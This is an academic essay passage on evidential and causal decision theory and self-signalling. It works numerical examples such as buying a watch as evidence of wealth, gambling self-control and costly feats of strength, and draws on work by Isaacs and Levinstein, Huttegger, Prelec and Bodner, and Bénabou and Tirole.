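The "tickle", T, is whatever the agent notices in herself before she acts. The conclusion is that P(rich | buy & T) = P(rich | T). When this holds, T screens off the act, which means that once she knows T, she learns nothing more about her type from the act.

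Suppose, for example, that half of the rich and one in a hundred of the poor feel a sudden urge to buy the watch, and that wealth affects who buys it only through this urge. If the woman notices the urge, her probability of being rich rises to 0.926 before she spends anything, and it stays there whether or not she buys. Under EDT, buying is then worth about 921,700 and not buying about 926,700. If she notices that she has no urge, her probability of being rich is 0.112 either way, and the values are about 116,000 and 121,000. In both cases EDT recommends keeping the money, by the same margin of 5,000 as CDT.

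Jeffrey's version of the defence doesn't need a common cause behind the act and the fact it indicates. He argued that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, so an agent who knows them has nothing left to learn from the act. But this doesn't help with John and the kidnappers. The meaning of his red light depends on whether he actually pays, and no feeling he has beforehand can substitute for that.

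### Whose purchases the rates describe

The tickle defence raises a question about where the purchase rates came from. Ordinarily, one would find them by watching shoppers, most of whom know roughly how much they have in the bank. Rich shoppers buy the watch more often mainly because they know they can afford it. The woman in the shop doesn't know how much she has, so her wealth can't influence her in this way, and the rates of 0.5 and 0.01 do not describe people like her.

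*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains what data each theory needs. For EDT, an agent should observe similar agents facing the same problem and record what they saw, what they did and how they fared. For CDT, it should in principle run an experiment that assigns acts to such agents at random. A shopper who has seen her balance faces a different problem from one who hasn't, so the woman should look at people who knew as little about their wealth as she does. If the rich and the poor among them buy at the same rate, buying is no evidence of wealth, and EDT gives the same values as CDT: 203,000 for buying and 208,000 for not buying.

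The two rates are probably not exactly the same. A woman who grew up with money may be less startled by a high price, even if she has forgotten her childhood or never knew what her parents had. Because so much money depends on her type, a very small difference is enough for EDT to recommend buying. Suppose that people who don't know their wealth buy the watch with probability 0.052 if they are rich and 0.05 if they are poor. Her probability of being rich is then 0.206 if she buys and 0.200 if she doesn't. Buying is very weak evidence of wealth, but EDT still values it at about 209,300, compared with about 207,700 for not buying.

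Correcting the data removes most of the evidence, but it doesn't settle what an evidentialist should do, because no one could estimate such rates accurately enough to tell 0.052 from 0.05. EDT recommends keeping the money only if the tickle defence removes almost all of the remaining evidence, and that depends on how well she knows her own mind.

### Agents who do not know their own beliefs and desires

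In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that no real agent has the self-knowledge that the tickle defence assumes. They call a condition luminous if an agent can know that it holds whenever it does. Nobody can feel the difference between degrees of belief of 0.523924357 and 0.523924358. People can also be wrong about larger matters, as when someone who thinks he cares more about losing weight than about snacks finds himself eating another biscuit.

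This ignorance can cost an agent money. Jane's confidence that it will rain is 0.5, but she thinks there is only a 0.5 chance that this is her confidence. Someone offers her a bet that pays her $2 if her confidence in rain is not 0.5 and costs her $1 if it is. She calculates that the bet has an expected value of $0.50, so she takes it. She is bound to lose because her confidence is 0.5.

Another of their examples is more like the watch case. Susan likes smoking, and believes that it doesn't cause cancer but that one underlying condition makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Someone offers her a Camel. She doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros, and one of these preferences is associated with the condition. Smoking the Camel would be evidence that she prefers Camels. In the version Isaacs and Levinstein describe, she does prefer them and thinks that people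 who do are at greater risk, though she isn't certain of either fact about herself. EDT tells her to refuse the cigarette, although refusing would do nothing for her health. The condition affects her choice through her desires, as the tickle defence requires, but she doesn't know what those desires are, so she still learns something from her choice.

The woman with the watch could be in the same position. Her upbringing may have given her a taste, which she has never noticed, for expensive things. If she buys the watch, she learns that she has this taste, which is some evidence that she is rich.

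Isaacs and Levinstein propose a remedy called self-confident decision theory. It evaluates each option using the agent's probabilities conditional on the beliefs, desires and available options that the agent really has, even if the agent doesn't know what they are. Jane would then turn down the bet. Susan would smoke, because given her actual preferences, smoking gives no further evidence about them. The woman would keep her money if her wealth could influence her choice only through her tastes and beliefs. The theory doesn't condition on her wealth itself, which is a fact about the world, like her height.

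A self-confident theory takes as given which options are available. This matters for capability because an agent can be wrong about what it is able to do. In one example, John sees 100 dollars on the pavement and bends down to get it, but his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital. Picking up the money was never an option for him. Suppose the watch cost 50,000, so that only the rich could pay for it, and no one would lend the woman the money. The theory would then take as given whether she could pay. If she could, she would have to be rich already, so paying would give her no further evidence of it. She could also find out by asking her bank whether the payment would go through.

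A self-confident agent may find its own behaviour hard to understand. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that it would bet its life for a nickel that it has the beliefs and desires it actually has, while fully expecting to die. They reply that an agent that doesn't know its own beliefs can't rely on ordinary decision theory for guidance either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the woman in the shop has to decide with the knowledge she has. Knowing that some calculation on her true desires would give the right answer doesn't tell her the answer, unless she can work out that every possibility leads to the same one.

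### How deliberation could remove the correlation

Agents that don't start with enough self-knowledge may be able to gain it by thinking a decision through. Huttegger models this process for Newcomb's problem. The agent begins with some probability of choosing each act. If an act is evidence about the world, the agent's beliefs about the world change as it becomes more likely to choose that act. This can change how good each act looks, and so how likely the agent is to choose it.

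In the watch example, suppose the woman accepts the public's purchase rates, so she starts with a 0.108 probability of buying. At each moment, this probability rises if buying looks better by EDT and falls if it looks worse, a rule that Huttegger takes from Brian Skyrms. If P(rich | buy) and P(rich | not buy) stay at 0.926 and 0.112 throughout, she becomes certain that she will buy. Her probability of being rich rises from 0.2 to 0.926, although she has only deliberated.

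Skyrms tried to build the tickle defence into the model. He assumed that the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, because by then it knows its own beliefs and desires. This did not produce the result Eells and Jeffrey had hoped for, because although deliberation can end with the woman certain that she won't buy, it can also get stuck when she is almost certain that she will. If she became surer of buying, the remaining news would be worth less than 5,000 and she would become less inclined to buy, while if she became less sure, the news would be worth more than 5,000 and she would become more inclined to buy. So she stays where the gap is exactly half a percentage point, and the act remains evidence of her wealth.

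Huttegger objects that a rational agent has no reason to stop thinking at this point. The two options look equally good, but the act and the state are still correlated, so the agent may have more to learn about itself. In his model the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other until they are equal, and then stay equal. The agent may at first favour the act that brings good news, but it favours the other act once the gap is small enough, and ends up certain that it will choose as CDT recommends. If each round of reflection halved the gap in the watch case, for example, the woman would favour buying for seven rounds and turn against it in the eighth, so she would buy if she had to choose after five.

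The model shows that an evidentialist who reflects in this way will agree with CDT, but Huttegger doesn't claim that all agents do reflect in this way. Deliberation may repeat itself without producing information. An agent may also believe that hidden factors influence its choices, or that a predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule that it accepts as correct. If an agent doesn't expect to act with integrity, the correlation can persist however long it deliberates, and EDT may keep recommending the act that brings good news.

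Lewis made a similar point against the tickle defence. He accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could never face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Such an agent may not be able to tell how strong its beliefs and desires are, or may be moved by something else. Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice, including CDT, idealises, and that it makes sense to compare the best version of each.

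Huttegger's reply is reasonable for comparing the two theories, but it is less helpful to an agent that doesn't know its own capability. The woman doesn't know her balance, so her wealth can affect her choice only through impulses that bypass her reasons, or through tastes and beliefs that she may or may not have noticed. If she has noticed them, the tickle defence works, because she already has the evidence and buying the watch would add nothing new. If she hasn't, buying can give her new evidence, but then the defence fails and EDT may favour buying.

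### Drawing the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues observe that taking an action can make an agent see itself as a certain type of person. They represent this with mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, so including it in the graph lets the researchers show how an act is evidence about the agent that performed it.

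Their examples are Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles, but the watch purchase can also be drawn as a graph. Let D be the decision to buy, W her wealth and U the money she ends up with. D and W both have arrows to U. Suppose the family circumstances that determined her wealth also shaped her spending habits. Then the mechanism of W has an arrow to her decision rule, which has an arrow to D.

EDT conditions on D, treating the purchase as something she has observed, so she can make inferences backwards along the arrows as well as forwards. The purchase is evidence about her decision rule, which is evidence about her family, which is evidence about her wealth and therefore about U. Statisticians call this a backdoor path. CDT instead treats the purchase as an intervention from outside, which deletes the arrow from the rule to the decision. The purchase still affects U through its price, but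 it is no longer evidence about the rule, so her probability of being rich doesn't change.

The graph also shows what would stop the flow of information under EDT. If she has seen her bank balance, W is known and the path ends there. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where EDT recommends taking both because the agent can see what they contain. If she knows her decision rule completely, the path ends at the rule, as the tickle defence claims. If she knows only part of the rule, the path stays partly open.

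### When the news is about the act itself

Sometimes the news matters in CDT as well. On the orthodox view, an act can inform an agent about things outside its control, but the agent shouldn't consider this information when it decides. Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, thinks this view fails to distinguish two kinds of news. An act can indicate that the agent's world is a good one, or that the act itself would make things better or worse. Gallow thinks a causal decision theorist should ignore the first kind and pay attention to the second.

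Evidence of capability is often of both kinds, because how much good an act does can depend on how capable the agent is. Suppose the watch would give a rich owner 6,000 worth of pleasure and a poor owner none, since a poor owner would lie awake thinking about the price. Buying it would then be a net gain of 1,000 for a rich woman and a net loss of 5,000 for a poor one. Under CDT, the expected value of buying is −3,800 if her probability of being rich is 0.2, and about 560 if it is 0.926. When she considers buying, she can reason that if she is someone who would buy this watch, she is probably rich enough to enjoy it.

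This differs from buying the watch to learn that she is rich, because the news concerns what the purchase would do for her. But the reasoning depends on how strongly buying correlates with being rich. If she knows as little about her wealth as the woman in the earlier case, buying may raise her probability of being rich only from 0.200 to 0.206, and the purchase is worthwhile only if that probability is at least 0.833.

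### Signals and tests

CDT allows the woman to learn from what she does. If she buys the watch on impulse, she can afterwards treat the purchase as evidence, updating by conditionalization whichever decision theory she follows. Frank Ramsey, whom Huttegger quotes, held that our present choices are irrelevant for us to any past event, but that other people, and we ourselves later on, can treat them as signs of the past. A causal decision theorist needn't go as far as Ramsey. She can accept even before she buys that buying would be evidence of wealth, as long as she doesn't count this as a reason to buy.

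When she updates, she has to account for her reason for buying the watch. If she bought it to get evidence of wealth, she should ask how often poor people who reasoned the same way would also have bought it. If they would have bought it as often as rich people, her purchase is no evidence that she is rich.

CDT may seem to undervalue self-knowledge, since accurate beliefs about oneself are useful. Pruss (2025), in *Epistemic utilities and decision theories*, considers a choice between chocolate ice cream, vanilla ice cream and none. You get evidence about which flavour you tend to prefer only if you choose one. If you care only about having accurate beliefs about your tendencies, EDT always favours at least one flavour over none, while CDT always favours none. Pruss thinks this looks bad for CDT, though he warns that his reasoning may be flawed.

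The watch example suggests that CDT's answer is more sensible than it looks. Suppose inaccuracy is the squared difference between her probability of being rich and the truth (1 if she is rich, 0 if she is poor). Before she acts, her expected inaccuracy is 0.16. Under EDT, it falls to about 0.07 if she buys the watch, because buyers are usually rich and would be right to think so. Under CDT, it rises to about 0.69, because there is still a 0.8 probability that she is poor, and if she is, the purchase will have made her almost sure that she is rich. She risks this mistake if she can buy the watch whatever her wealth but then treats the purchase as if only her wealth could have produced it.

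A test doesn't have this problem. Suppose the woman has an unopened bank statement at home, and that rich and poor people are equally likely to open such letters. Her decision to open it is then no evidence about her wealth. She can't choose the figure inside, and reading it will move her probability of being rich to 1 or 0. Beforehand, there is a 0.8 chance that she will learn she is poor. Translating a page of Greek tests skill in the same way.

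Under CDT, such a test can be valuable for what it allows her to do afterwards. Suppose she is considering an investment that would earn her 10,000 if she is rich enough to wait for the returns and lose her 4,000 if she isn't. With a 0.2 probability of being rich, she expects to lose 1,200, so she should decline. If she opens the statement first, she can invest if she is rich and decline if she isn't. This is worth 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 on average, so she should be willing to pay up to that much to see the statement. If she instead buys the watch and trusts the purchase as evidence that she is rich, she will invest whether she is rich or poor. Under CDT, she then expects to lose 1,200 on the investment in addition to the 5,000 she spent on the watch.

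Naive EDT ranks these options the other way round. It values buying the watch and then investing at about 930,600, and opening the statement at only 210,000. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which EDT likewise recommends paying a dollar not to find out what is in the closed box. They consider this less embarrassing than John's case, because the agent who pays is protecting a later choice from information that would change it. That reason doesn't apply to the woman who prefers the watch, because after reading the statement she would keep her 5,000 and make the right decision about the investment, whichever type she turned out to be.

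## When the signaller and the observer are the same agent

A woman who buys a watch to get evidence of her wealth learns nothing if poor women would buy it just as often for the same reason. Likewise, if a man carries a heavy pack up a hill because he wants to think of himself as strong, it seems that the climb can't give him evidence of his strength, since he knows why he did it.

*Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) discusses the same problem for generosity. A person who gives 25 cents to charity can't take the gift as evidence that he is altruistic, because feeling generous is worth 25 cents even to someone who doesn't care about the poor. But if a month's salary is too much to pay for the feeling alone, only people who also care about the poor will give that much, and the gift is evidence of altruism even though the giver wanted that evidence. The wish to see oneself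 as altruistic therefore weakens the evidence, but removes it completely only when the wish is strong enough to make people who care about the poor and people who don't act alike.

### The self-signalling model

Prelec and Bodner assume that an agent gets two kinds of reward from an act. Outcome utility is the value of what the act causes, and diagnostic utility is the value of what it reveals about the agent's type. The agent chooses the act x with the highest total:

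Total utility = u(x, θ) + λ × Σ V(θ) × [f(θ | x) − f(θ)]

Here θ is the agent's type and u(x, θ) is the outcome utility of x for that type. V(θ) is how good the agent would feel if it found out for certain that its type was θ. The agent's probabilities for its type are f(θ) before the act and f(θ | x) after it, so the sum is the change in the expected value of V. The weight the agent gives to this change is λ.

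The type appears in the outcome utility, so it affects the choice, but the agent can't discover it by introspection beforehand. In Prelec and Bodner's words, the "gut" knows the type and the conscious mind does not. Their examples are willpower and tolerance of cold water, which affect what people do at the moment of choice but which people can't work out by imagining the situation. The idea is plausible for strength, because a pack feels heavier to a weak man when he has to decide whether to keep climbing. It is less plausible for a bank balance the agent has never seen.

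Diagnostic utility also differs from the good news that gave the woman in the shop a reason to act under EDT, because she cared only about money. An agent with diagnostic utility enjoys believing that it is rich or strong, and its act causes that belief. An agent that follows CDT can therefore count the pleasure as a reason to act, if it expects the act to convince it.

### Three ways to read one's own act

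To use the formula, the agent needs a way to get from the act to its new probabilities, f(θ | x). It could use an exogenous reading, one that comes from outside, such as a doctor's list of warning signs or the general public's purchase rates. It could also read the act at face value, as if outcome utility alone had produced it. Or it could use what Prelec and Bodner call a true interpretation, which accounts for the agent's wish to hear good news.

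Their main example is about a casual sexual encounter, but the same model works for gambling. Suppose a man stands outside a casino for the first time. His temptation to go in is the sum of his lasting inclination to gamble and the pull of this evening, which he can't tell apart. Each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so his temptation is between 0 and 2, and he goes in if it is above some threshold. Before he decides, his best estimate of his inclination is 0.50. The table gives his estimate afterwards and how often he should expect to gamble on similar future evenings.

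| Threshold | Chance that he gambles | Estimated inclination if he stays out | Estimated inclination if he gambles | Expected future gambling if he stays out | Expected future gambling if he gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 0.17 | 0.55 | 67% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 0.45 | 0.83 | 10% | 33% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

If his threshold is 0.5, he usually gambles, so staying out is very good news about his inclination. If it is 1.5, he usually stays out, so he learns little from doing so again. A threshold of 2 amounts to a strict rule against gambling. He learns nothing about his inclination by following the rule, because he would have stayed out whatever it was. But he still has a reason to follow it. Only the strongest possible temptation could make him break the rule, so a single lapse would suggest that his inclination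 was as high as it could be.

Prelec and Bodner compare two men with different worries. Tom doesn't want to be someone inclined to gamble, while Harry cares only about how often he will gamble in future. Suppose a visit has other costs of 2/3. Without diagnostic utility, either man would go in whenever his temptation was above 2/3, which is 78% of the time. If λ is 1, both men raise their threshold to 1 and gamble half the time. A man whose temptation is exactly 1 would gain 1/3 from going in but lose 1/3 in diagnostic utility, the gap between 0.33 and 0.67 in the table.

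If λ is 3, Tom never gambles, but Harry still does about 16% of the time. As gambling becomes rarer, a lapse is still bad news about Tom's inclination, but Harry can tell himself that he will rarely lapse again.

These thresholds assume true interpretations. Prelec and Bodner also consider people who misjudge their own motives, which gives four combinations. For Tom, with λ at 1 where he has the wish for good news, his average estimate of his inclination afterwards would be:

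| | Has no wish for good news | Wishes for good news |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the act at face value | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Allows for a wish for good news | 0.59 | 0.50 |

In the top right cell, Tom stays out partly to feel good about himself but gives himself full credit for staying out, so his view of himself is too favourable. Prelec and Bodner call this normal self-deception and think it may be close to how people behave. In the bottom left cell, he looks for an ulterior motive that he doesn't have, so he is too hard on himself. His view of himself is right on average only when his interpretation of his choice matches his motives.

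### A feat that costs the weak more

Prelec and Bodner's model can be applied to an example about strength, though they don't work through one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and can perform a feat that costs it 2 if it is strong and 6 if it is weak. The feat has no other consequences. The agent enjoys believing that it is strong, and the value of this belief is V times the probability it assigns to being strong. It correctly infers this probability from its own actions.

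If V is between 2 and 6, there is an equilibrium in which only the strong type performs the feat, so whether the agent performs it reveals whether it is strong or weak. A strong agent gives up 2 for a belief worth V, while a weak agent would have to give up 6, which is more than V.

If V is above 6, the weak type would also perform the feat to gain that belief, so it can no longer prove strength. Suppose V is 9 and the weak type performs the feat half the time. Out of every four agents, two are strong and perform it, one is weak and performs it, and one is weak and doesn't. Two of the three who perform it are strong, so performing it supports a belief of 2/3 in being strong. That belief is worth 6, which equals the feat's cost to the weak type. A weak agent therefore has no reason to prefer either choice, and the pattern is stable. The weak type performs the feat more often as V rises, and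 from V = 12 every agent may perform it. Performing it then leaves the probability of being strong at 1/2, but agents continue because they would take holding back as a sign of weakness.

| Value of certainty, V | Who performs the feat | Belief after performing it | Belief after not performing it | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All strong agents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | All strong agents and half of weak ones | 2/3 | 0 | 2.5 |
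| 12 | Everyone | 1/2 | 0 (nobody does this) | 4 |

The more the agent wants to believe it is strong, the less it learns from the feat and the more it gives up. At V = 9, even a strong agent would be better off if the feat were impossible. It gives up 2 for a belief worth 6, which leaves it with 4. Without the feat, it would still assign probability 1/2 to being strong, a belief worth 4.5.

There can also be an equilibrium in which nobody performs the feat and every agent continues to assign a probability of 1/2 to being strong. If the agent would take an unexpected feat as proof of strength, a strong agent could gain V/2 by performing it at a cost of 2, so this equilibrium holds only when V is at most 4. When V is between 2 and 4, both equilibria are possible, and two agents with the same abilities and desires could act differently because one expects to prove itself and the other doesn't.

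If the agent would instead dismiss a surprise feat as a fluke, the equilibrium in which nobody acts could hold at higher values of V. Game theorists often rule out such interpretations with a test by Cho and Kreps, under which an observer should attribute a surprise act only to types that could gain from it. While V is below 12, a weak agent would lose by performing the feat even if it then became certain that it was strong. The agent should therefore treat a surprise feat as proof of strength, and the equilibrium fails the test once V is above 4.

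When every agent performs the feat, a strong one may have to do more to stand out. Prelec and Bodner expect agents who interpret their own actions correctly to keep escalating until they reach perfection. Suppose V is 15 and the agent can repeat the feat. If every agent performs it once, doing so proves nothing. Performing it three times costs a weak agent 18, which is more than any belief about its strength is worth. The same three feats cost a strong agent 6 and make it certain of its strength, which leaves it with 9, compared with 5.5 if it performs the feat once like everyone else.

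A promise to perform the feat is much weaker evidence than performing it. Prelec and Bodner point out that when someone makes a binding resolution that may never take effect, the diagnostic utility is immediate, but the outcome utility counts only in proportion to the chance that the resolution takes effect. Suppose an agent with V at 5 volunteers for a feat that it has a one in ten chance of having to perform. At that V, only the strong type would perform the feat itself. But volunteering has an expected cost of 0.2 for the strong type and 0.6 for the weak type, so both may volunteer and learn nothing from it.

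The wish for a good self-image can also discourage useful acts. In Prelec and Bodner's example, a person avoids joining a dating service because joining would mean admitting that he hadn't found a partner in the usual way. A weak student might refuse a tutor for a similar reason, even though lessons would make her more capable.

### Why the average belief does not move

When the agent reads its acts correctly, its expected belief after choosing is the same as its belief before. To find the expected belief, take the probability of being strong after each choice, multiply it by the probability of that choice, and add the results:

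P(act) × P(strong | act) + P(no act) × P(strong | no act)
= P(strong & act) + P(strong & no act)
= P(strong)

The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability, and the third is true because the agent either acts or doesn't. In the example with V at 9, the agent performs the feat with probability 3/4 and then has a belief of 2/3. Otherwise its belief is 0. Its average belief is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the belief it started with.

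If the value of a belief is proportional to the probability it assigns to being strong, the average diagnostic utility is zero. In total, the agents who perform the feat gain as much self-image as the others lose, so the cost of the feat is a net loss. Prelec and Bodner accept this consequence. An agent that interprets its own actions correctly can't improve its self-image on average, but fear of what a lapse would reveal can still motivate it.

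The post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee observed. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from escaping. But fleeing and staying can't both be evidence of guilt. An agent makes the same mistake in its own favour if it counts lifting a weight as evidence that it is strong, and declining to lift it as evidence that it is too strong to need to prove anything.

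The good and bad news don't have to be equally likely. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a large chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a small chance of strong evidence in the other. In the casino example with a threshold of 1.5, Tom has a 7/8 chance of lowering his estimate by about 0.05 and a 1/8 chance of raising it by 0.33.

For this reason, most people can overestimate themselves without anyone breaking Bayes' rule. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, imagine a population in which two thirds of people receive a signal that they have low ability, and three quarters of those people forget it. The other third receive no signal, which is good news. Five sixths of the population then remember no bad news. They know they might have forgotten some, so each should put the probability of being in the able third at (1/3)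 / (5/6) = 0.4. That is above the population average of 1/3, so five sixths of people think they are better than average. The remaining sixth know they have low ability, so the average belief is still 5/6 × 0.4 = 1/3. The able people underestimate themselves, because they can't be sure they didn't forget a bad signal.

The proof uses the agent's own probabilities, so it describes what the agent should expect but doesn't guarantee that it's right. An agent that takes its acts at face value can improve its self-image on average, as Tom did when his estimate fell to 0.39, but only by believing something false.

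### When the information is still worth its cost

As with the woman's bank statement, the average gain can be positive if the agent will use what it learns to make a decision. Skyrms sets out the general argument, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose an agent can choose an act A now, or first run a free experiment that has several possible results e. With K standing for the possible states of the world and U for utility, the two options are worth:

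Choosing now: max over A of Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Choosing afterwards: Σ P(e) × [max over A of Σ P(K | e) × U(A & K)]

Choosing after seeing the result can't be worth less than choosing before, because the agent could ignore the result and choose the same act. It is worth more if at least one possible result would lead the agent to a better choice.

A feat is worth performing only if the improvement is larger than the cost. Suppose that after deciding whether to perform the feat, the agent is unexpectedly invited to join an expedition. Joining is worth 10 to a strong agent and −14 to a weak one. If the agent has a 1/2 probability of being strong, it would expect to lose 2 by joining, so it would decline.

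If only strong agents had performed the feat, they would join and weak agents would stay at home. This would improve the average result by 5, more than the feat's average cost of 1. At V = 9, agents that performed the feat would also join, because they would believe with probability 2/3 that they are strong, and so expect to gain 2. Three quarters of agents performed it, so the average improvement is 1.5, less than the average cost of 2.5. At V = 12, the feat gives no information and costs 4. An agent that badly wants to believe it is strong can therefore benefit less from the same feat than one that wants this only moderately.

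The value of a belief about oneself can also be out of proportion to its probability. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a survey of economic research on self-image, allows this value to be linear, concave or convex. If it is concave, the agent gains less from good news than it loses from equally likely bad news of the same size. Suppose an agent values a probability p of being strong at 10 × √p. At p = 1/2, remaining uncertain is worth about 7.1, while finding out the truth is worth 5 on average, so the agent would give something up to avoid finding out. If the value is 10 × p², which is convex, remaining uncertain is worth 2.5 and finding out is worth 5, so the agent would give something up to find out.

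The ability to change plans makes the value of a belief convex. If an agent can join or decline the expedition, further doubt doesn't change its expected payoff once it is doubtful enough to stay home, but each increase in confidence raises that payoff once it is confident enough to go. For an agent that simply enjoys thinking well of itself, the value may be concave instead. Economists haven't settled on one shape for this pleasure, so the model doesn't predict whether an agent that cares about its self-image will seek or avoid tests of its ability.

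### An agent that has forgotten its reasons

In the example of the feat, an agent that remembered a cost of 6 would know that it was weak, whatever it had done. Self-signalling therefore requires the agent to know what it did without full access to the act's cost. Prelec and Bodner place this gap between the gut and the conscious mind, while Bénabou and Tirole place it between an earlier and a later self.

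Bénabou and Tirole think that people remember acts better than feelings. Someone can easily recall whether they went for a run last week, but will find it hard to say how cold and stiff they felt. People also have an incentive to misremember their feelings, which nobody else can check, while acts often leave a record. So the later self has to infer its abilities from what it did.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004) use this idea in *Willpower and Personal Rules* to explain how people keep promises to themselves. A person has either a strong or a weak will and doesn't know which. Twice, he decides whether to attempt something demanding and, if he does, whether to persevere when it becomes unpleasant. He discovers how strong his will is while struggling. Later he can't recall this directly, but he may remember whether he gave up.

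On the second occasion, a strong-willed person who tries will persevere, and a weak-willed one will give up halfway. Suppose that persevering is worth 10 and giving up halfway is worth 2. Not trying offers an immediate pleasure that feels worth 6 at the time, though the person would value it at only 1.5 beforehand. He will try only if he thinks the probability that he is strong-willed is at least 1/2, since 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 2 = 6. Beforehand, he would want himself to try even if he were certain to give up, because 2 is more than 1.5. He therefore has a reason on the first occasion to keep his later self confident that he is strong-willed.

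Suppose he starts out believing with probability 0.4 that his will is strong, has attempted the task the first time, and always remembers a lapse. If his will is weak but his craving isn't overwhelming, he perseveres with probability 2/3. Remembering that he persevered then raises the probability that his will is strong to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 1/2, just enough to make him willing to try again. If weak-willed people persevered more often, perseverance would be weaker evidence of a strong will, and he wouldn't be confident enough to try again. Similarly, weak agents performed the feat at V = 9 no more often than would keep it informative.

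The result depends on how well the person remembers his lapses. A weak-willed person who recalls lapses only half the time perseveres with probability 1/3, and one who recalls a third of them or fewer always gives up. A lapse that he will probably forget does little harm to his confidence, so he has less reason to persevere. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why people who want to control themselves keep records of their spending or eating.

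Good behaviour that someone else enforces doesn't give him this evidence. If strict parents make him persevere on the first occasion, his probability stays at 0.4, and he won't try when he is free to choose. The parents' control makes both types act alike, just as a strict rule that everyone follows does. But someone who follows his own rule could still learn something by breaking it, an option the child doesn't have.

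Bénabou and Tirole also let the cost of persevering vary, so that stopping is sometimes reasonable. A strong-willed person with low confidence may then keep going even when the cost is higher than the benefit, because stopping would leave him without the proof he needs to try again. They suggest that some misers, workaholics and anorexics behave this way. For someone with more confidence, there can be several equilibria. In one, he accepts illness or an unusually hard day as an excuse for stopping. In another, he treats every lapse as a sign of weakness, so he never lets himself stop. An observer who knew only how much effort he made couldn't tell how much self-control he needed, or whether he was following a rule with no exceptions.

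### An agent that misreads its reasons

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the later self has forgotten why it acted but knows how strong-willed and weak-willed people behave, so its beliefs are right on average. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) describes an agent that remembers its acts but has a wrong theory of why it performed them. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but never revises that theory.

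One of their applications is exercise, which is unpleasant now and beneficial later. Suppose the future benefit of some amount of exercise is 10. A man weights future benefits at 0.6, so this one motivates him by 6. He thinks his weight is 0.9, so he expects it to motivate him by 9. He therefore exercises less than he expected. Since he is sure that he cares that much about the future, he concludes that exercise must be more unpleasant for him than he thought.

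In their model, how pleasant exercise is on a given day depends partly on a lasting fact about the agent and partly on that day's conditions. The agent remembers how much he exercised but not the day's conditions. To explain the missing 3 units of motivation, he infers that conditions were bad. If the lasting fact and the day's conditions each have half the weight, conditions must have seemed 6 units worse to make up for 3 units of motivation. When he infers the same thing day after day, he eventually decides that the lasting fact about himself is 6 units worse than it is. Heidhues and colleagues give the general formula

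θ̃ = Θ + (β̃ − β) × κ / (1 − l)

where Θ is the true lasting fact and θ̃ is what the agent comes to believe. His actual weight on the future is β and the weight he believes he has is β̃. The future harm of the activity is κ, which is −10 here because exercise is beneficial, and l is the share of weight on the lasting fact. With these numbers, the error is 0.3 × (−10) / 0.5 = −6.

This belief lowers his motivation by another 3 units, compared with someone who is equally impatient but knows it, so he exercises even less. Heidhues and colleagues prove that such a mistake is always self-defeating in problems where the lasting fact and the day's conditions push the best choice in the same direction. The agent does worse, by the standards he wishes he lived up to, than he would have done if he had known his real motives.

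Heidhues and colleagues write about a false belief that exercise has large personal costs. If an impatient person takes those costs as a sign that his body is unsuited to exercise, he wrongly concludes that he is weak. The same reasoning can lead an agent to overestimate itself. A man who gives away money to win admiration, but thinks he cares little about admiration, might conclude that he gives because he can easily afford to.

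A mistake of this kind can be very hard for the agent to discover. Once the man believes that exercise is unusually unpleasant for him, he predicts exactly how often he will go to the gym, so his experience seems to confirm the belief. Heidhues and colleagues use the term "self-observation equilibrium" for a belief that an agent's own actions give it no reason to revise. The mistake becomes visible when incentives change. If the future benefit of exercise doubled to 20, he would expect his motivation to rise by 9, but it would rise by only 6. He might still explain this away by deciding that exercise was even more unpleasant than he had thought.

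The agent in this model isn't self-signalling, because it doesn't choose its acts to influence what it will believe. Heidhues and colleagues note that self-signalling is a separate issue from misunderstanding the reasons for one's own acts. An agent could do both, by working hard to look strong to itself and then misunderstanding why it had worked hard.

### How this differs from signalling to someone else

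Spence's applicants want the employer to think well of them even if they are unproductive. When the signaller and the observer are the same agent, that agent bears both the cost of the signal and the consequences of a false belief. A weak agent that convinces itself it is strong may join the expedition and lose 14. An agent has reason to fool itself only if it enjoys the belief enough to make up for such mistakes, or if confidence will make it work harder.

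The interests of earlier and later selves can still conflict, and the earlier self doesn't always want the later one to feel capable. Bénabou and Tirole consider tasks in which ability can replace effort, such as an exam that a student only has to pass. If the student thinks she is very able, she may stop studying too early, so she has a reason to dismiss her good marks as luck, which they call defensive pessimism. If she does, she will underestimate her ability, and someone trying to infer it from her long hours of study may underestimate it too.

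An agent also has evidence about itself that an employer lacks. A job applicant could feel how difficult her courses were for her while she was taking them. If she still remembers, that memory may screen off the fact that she finished, as in the tickle defence.

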